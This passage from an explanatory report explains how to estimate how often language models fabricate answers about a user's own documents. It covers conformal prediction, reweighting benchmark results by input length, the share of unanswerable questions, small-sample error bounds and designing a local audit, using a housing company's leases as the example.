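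Token probabilities may behave the same way. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* reports that the next-token distribution became sharper as the context grew, even where the model's top prediction was wrong. That study measured ordinary text prediction, not question answering, and used models from 2024 or earlier.

Accuracy usually falls as the context gets longer. In Roig's larger study, the median drop across 26 models was 10.4 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. If a model's average confidence stayed the same, its overconfidence would grow by as much as its accuracy fell. An evaluator could test this directly with RIKER by asking for a percentage confidence with each answer at each context length.

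Agents that work through many steps also build up a long context, but length isn't the only thing that affects their confidence. In *Last Step Matters*, average confidence fell from 77% halfway through a task to 65% at the end, while only 31% of the tasks succeeded. A long context therefore doesn't always raise confidence, especially when it includes evidence that the task is going badly.

### Conformal prediction

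Conformal prediction can guarantee an error rate even when a model's confidence is poorly calibrated. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a way to impose calibration from outside the model. The method returns a set of possible answers large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability.

Suppose the company wants that probability to be at least 90%. It collects 99 questions about rents with known answers and scores each as 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its cut-off. For a new question, it scores every candidate answer the same way, including each rent in the bundle and "no lease names this tenant", and returns all those that score no higher than the cut-off. In general, with n questions and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is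 the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the 99 old questions and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order. If so, and if no scores are tied, the score of the new question's right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. It has a 90% chance of ranking from 1 to 90, in which case the set includes the right answer. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores make the sets larger, and a set of 40 rents is useless even when it contains the right one.

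The guarantee is also an average over all questions. If 90% of questions have an answer in the leases and 10% don't, the sets could include the right response for 95% of the first kind and only 45% of the second. The overall rate would still be 90%, even though the method would fail on most questions about people like Reyes.

A change in the input distribution can break exchangeability. If the 99 questions concern single leases and the new one concerns a bundle of 300, the model may give the right answer a lower probability and so a higher score. If only 70% of right answers for the bundle score below the old cut-off, the sets will contain the right answer 70% of the time instead of the guaranteed 90%, and the output won't show the drop. The rate could also stay at 90% or rise if the scores did not increase, but the method can't guarantee this.

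Weighting each old question by how much more common its kind of input is in use than in the calibration set can restore the guarantee, if the weights are right. As with reweighted error rates, this fails if the calibration set has few or no long bundles. Collecting new calibration questions from real bundles is safer, but they need to come from many bundles. Questions about the same bundle share its near-matches and layout, so 99 questions from three bundles may provide little information about a fourth.

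## Estimating the error rate for a particular use

The housing company wants to know how often a model will invent answers about its own leases. It can't learn this from a published fabrication rate, which is an average over a test set with a different mix of documents and questions from the company's.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes two things a test score might estimate: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across a wider population of similar questions. The company needs a third figure, for its own questions, which may not be similar to those in the test. A larger test gives a more precise estimate of generalized accuracy, but it doesn't make the test questions any more like the company's.

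### Reweighting a test result

If a test reports results by input length, the company can average them again, weighting each length by its share of the company's own inputs. This applies the reweighting formula from the discussion of P and Q to groups of inputs. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Input length | Fabrication rate | Share of test | Share in a mostly short use | Share in a mostly long use |
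|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K tokens | 2% | 33.3% | 80% | 10% |
| 128K | 10% | 33.3% | 15% | 30% |
| 200K | 25% | 33.3% | 5% | 60% |
| Average fabrication rate | | 12.3% | 4.35% | 18.2% |

The same model fabricates about four times as often in one use as in the other, and the average rate from the test is wrong for both. In the use with mostly short inputs, the longest 5% of inputs account for 29% of the fabrications, so a company could prevent many of them by splitting up those inputs.

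This estimate again assumes that the model does equally well on test inputs and real inputs within each class, an assumption that *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) states formally. If poor scans and near-identical clauses pushed the real rate at 200K to 40%, the average for the mostly long use would be 27.2%, and the calculation would not show that the estimate was wrong. Narrower classes, such as scanned and typed bundles at each length, make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer test questions in each class.

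Users can do none of this if a test's publishers release only the overall average. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that publishers also release scores weighted for a few typical uses, along with results for the areas where a model does worst. The choice of weights can change which system looks best. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the preferred combination of model and prompting method depended on how much weight each task received.

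### How many questions have no answer

The rates above apply only to unanswerable questions. To estimate the fabrication rate across all questions, the company has to multiply them by the share of questions that are unanswerable.

| Share of questions with no answer | Fabrications per 1,000 questions, mostly short use | Mostly long use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 6.5 | 27.3 |
| 50% | 21.8 | 91.0 |

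A test's designer chooses this share, which differed greatly between the two RIKER studies. A user rarely knows it, and it can matter more than the choice of model.

The table also uses the same share of unanswerable questions for every length. Suppose that in the mostly short use, the share is instead 5% at 32K, 10% at 128K and 40% at 200K. Overall, 7.5% of questions are unanswerable, and multiplying that by 4.35% gives 3.3 fabrications per 1,000 questions. Working through each length separately gives 7.3, because the unanswerable questions are concentrated where the model fabricates most.

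Published estimates of the share of questions that are unanswerable vary widely. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a system that fills in forms from a student's documents. In automated testing, the system flagged about 15–20% of the questions as unanswerable. This only roughly indicates the true share, because it excludes unanswerable questions that the system answered and includes any answerable ones it flagged by mistake.

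In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) gave four models 510 commercial contracts and asked each model to extract 41 kinds of clause or mark them as absent. The models' error rates imply that about 68% of the clauses they looked for were absent, which is unsurprising because every contract was checked against the same list. The fourth column below gives the share of each model's reported clauses that were wrong, either because the contract has no such clause or because the content didn't match the experts' annotation. The last column recalculates that share for a use where only 20% of the clauses are absent, assuming the models' other error rates stay the same.

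| Model | Invented an absent clause | Missed a present clause | Wrong among reported clauses, as tested | Wrong if 20% were absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 4.5% | 65.5% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 62.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.4% | 10.8% | 63.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 18.0% | 63.7% | 57.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash moves from last place to a near-tie for first. It invents absent clauses more often than the other models, but this adds less to its error rate when fewer clauses are absent.

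### Differences between types of claim

Even when a test has the right mix of lengths and unanswerable questions, its average error rate may not show where the errors are. Yadav and Gurugubelli sorted the clauses into four types and measured how often the content was wrong when a model had correctly found a clause.

| Model | All types | Numbers | Obligations and rights | Facts such as party names | Dates and durations |
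|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 36.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.8% | 70.3% | 64.8% | 44.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.1% | 66.8% | 69.1% | 39.3% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 74.3% | 73.6% | 46.9% | 35.1% |

Each model's error rate differs by 38 to 41 percentage points between its best and worst types, while the four models' overall rates differ by less than six. A company that only wanted expiry dates would see roughly half the average error rate, and one that wanted liability caps would see a rate well above average. Error rates also vary within a type. Among the obligations, the average across the models ranged from 42.7% for clauses on ending a contract without cause to 88.6% for clauses on services owed after it ends.

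Llama 3.3 was the most accurate at detecting whether a clause was present, and it invented the fewest clauses. But it missed 52.8% of the numeric clauses and extracted only 12.1% of them with the right content.

The models also made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 had almost the same overall error rate, but 21.0% of GPT-5.2's content errors added a condition that the contract lacked, while 23.7% of Qwen3's left out a condition that it contained. A reader can check an added condition against the clause, but nothing in the output shows that a condition is missing.

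These rates don't measure unsupported claims alone, because an extract also fails if it quotes the contract accurately but leaves out an exception, which may make it incomplete rather than unsupported. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged all the extracts, and nobody validated its labels against human ones. A judge can compare two dates more easily than two long obligations, so some of the 40-point gap could come from the judge. Finding the same pattern in all four models doesn't rule this out, because the same judge scored them all. Yadav and Gurugubelli advise measuring the rates again on representative documents for each new use.

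Uneven results also occur outside contracts. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) measured how evenly models performed across the subject areas of 19 benchmarks and found that the average score reflected performance in the individual areas much better on some benchmarks than on others.

### How much a small sample can show

The company can avoid many of these assumptions by testing the model on its own documents, but it will probably have only a few hundred questions. If the model fabricates at a true rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no fabrications in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

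p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no errors in 300 trials, this upper limit is about 1%. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", is to divide 3 by the number of trials. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned that seeing no events doesn't prove there is no risk. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, makes the same argument about critical errors, such as a wrong amount on an invoice. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 2,995 trials without an error.

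Many tests are far smaller. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compares ways of searching a document and includes five unanswerable questions. Two systems fabricated no answers to these five, but that result is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to 45%. One of the two also abstained on eight answerable questions, so its result partly reflects a general reluctance to answer.

If the company does find errors, the usual textbook confidence interval can be misleading. For three fabrications in 100 trials, it runs from −0.3% to 6.3%, while the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for rare events, runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found in simulations that the textbook method often gives intervals that are too narrow when samples are small and rates are close to 0 or 1. She calculates that estimating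 a rate of 5% to within 2.5 points takes about 314 observations. For a fabrication rate, each observation is an unanswerable question, so if 15% of real questions are unanswerable, the company would need to sample about 2,100 questions.

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but questions about the same documents usually aren't. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,030 independent questions.

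A standard approximation for this loss is the design effect, 1 + ρ × (B − 1), where B is the number of questions per bundle. The correlation ρ is 0 if results within a bundle are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The table shows which fabrication rates would be ruled out by 300 questions without a fabrication.

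| Source of the 300 questions | Effective sample size | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of 300 bundles | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 from each of 10 bundles, ρ = 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 30 from each of 10 bundles, ρ = 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 30 from each of 10 bundles, ρ = 1 | 10 | 26% |

A sample with no failures gives no information about ρ, because it can't show whether failures cluster. The company has to assume a value or take one from an earlier audit. The correction matters less if the model will only answer questions about the sampled bundles, since the company then doesn't need to generalise to new ones.

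Running the same question several times doesn't add independent cases either. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) reports a test in which a system abstained on every run when the evidence was removed. All the runs used the same input, so the paper rightly counts the result as one observation.

### Running a local audit

The company should start with a random sample of real requests, keeping each question with the documents it was about. If long inputs are rare, it can oversample them and reweight the results. The sample should exclude any requests used to choose the model or write the prompt. If the system isn't in use yet, staff can write the questions, but people who know the documents may mostly ask about things that are in them.

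Next, someone has to find the evidence for each question or establish that there is none. This gives the company its own estimate of the share of questions that are unanswerable, though confirming that an answer is absent is slow.

A natural sample may contain too few unanswerable questions, so the company can make more by removing evidence. For a question about Okafor's rent, it would delete her lease, along with any amendment or payment record that gives the figure, and ask again. A third version, which keeps the evidence about Okafor's rent but removes another tenant's lease, would show whether deleting a document changes the answer even when the evidence is still there.

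*Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) used this kind of control for 59 of its 64 questions. Across all 64, deleting the relevant passage lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 77.6 percentage points. On the 59 with a control, the share was 81.4 points higher after deleting an irrelevant passage of similar length than after deleting the relevant one. The researchers chose questions that the model had previously got right only with the passage, so the size of the drop isn't typical. They measured lost correct answers, not fabrications.

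Questions made this way may differ from naturally unanswerable ones. Okafor was a real tenant, but a user might misspell a name or ask about a building the company never owned. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) partly addresses this with a method for generating six kinds of unanswerable question from a user's own documents. Removal may also work better on some documents than on others. In the clinical timeline study, one removal procedure succeeded on 507 of 561 synthetic notes, and it probably succeeded more often on longer, more detailed notes. The company should therefore report results for natural and artificial questions separately.

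People should then label the answers, ideally without knowing which version of the documents the model received. Automatic checkers can mislabel many answers. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 606 errors that an automatic checker had flagged and confirmed only 284 as hallucinations. The checker was wrong about 235, and the other 87 came from differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. A model given a large batch of documents to audit can also invent errors, as one did in *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) when asked to find planted errors in more documents than it could handle. If the company can't label every answer by hand, it can use an automatic judge and correct the result with a hand-labelled sample.

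The report should give the number of errors and trials for each length and type of claim, with an interval for each rate. With three lengths and four types of claim, showing that every combination has an error rate below about 1% would take 12 × 300 = 3,600 independent trials with no errors. A company that can't afford that many could concentrate on the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, such as rents and notice periods. Lonkar recommends setting a separate limit for each kind of critical error and comparing it with the upper end of the interval, so that good results elsewhere can't compensate for a failure.

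A new model, prompt or search system requires a new audit. Asking the old and new models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because both tend to make errors on the same questions. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference compared with asking each model separate questions. But if the company adjusts the system after seeing the results, it needs fresh questions to test the adjusted version.

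### Published audits

The closest published example is *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, a newsroom study by Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025). They collected 300 news articles, court documents and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM five questions using sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted only 100 files, so they did not test it on the largest set. One of the researchers checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 (30%).

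Even if the responses were independent, the 95% interval for that rate would run from 18% to 45%. But they came from five questions about one collection, and the researchers say they can't establish precise error rates. The kinds of error are more informative than the rate. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they turned a senator's opinion into a statement of fact or claimed without evidence that an article was written for a general audience. An audit whose questions covered only rents and dates would miss errors like these.

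In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records and let them answer that the data were lacking. For each system, they chose a confidence threshold below which a clinician would review the answer, then checked the threshold on separate cases. Two systems with accuracies of 72.8% and 72.5% needed clinicians to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases, respectively, to reach a target of 76%. Systems with similar error rates can therefore need quite different amounts of review to be used safely. The figures depend on an assumption about how often the reviewers are right, and the cases came from a benchmark rather than a hospital's daily work.

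Neither study removed evidence from the inputs to measure fabrication. A search found no published audit that removed evidence from real long inputs, labeled the outputs by hand, and reported results separately by input length and claim type, though companies may have run such audits privately.
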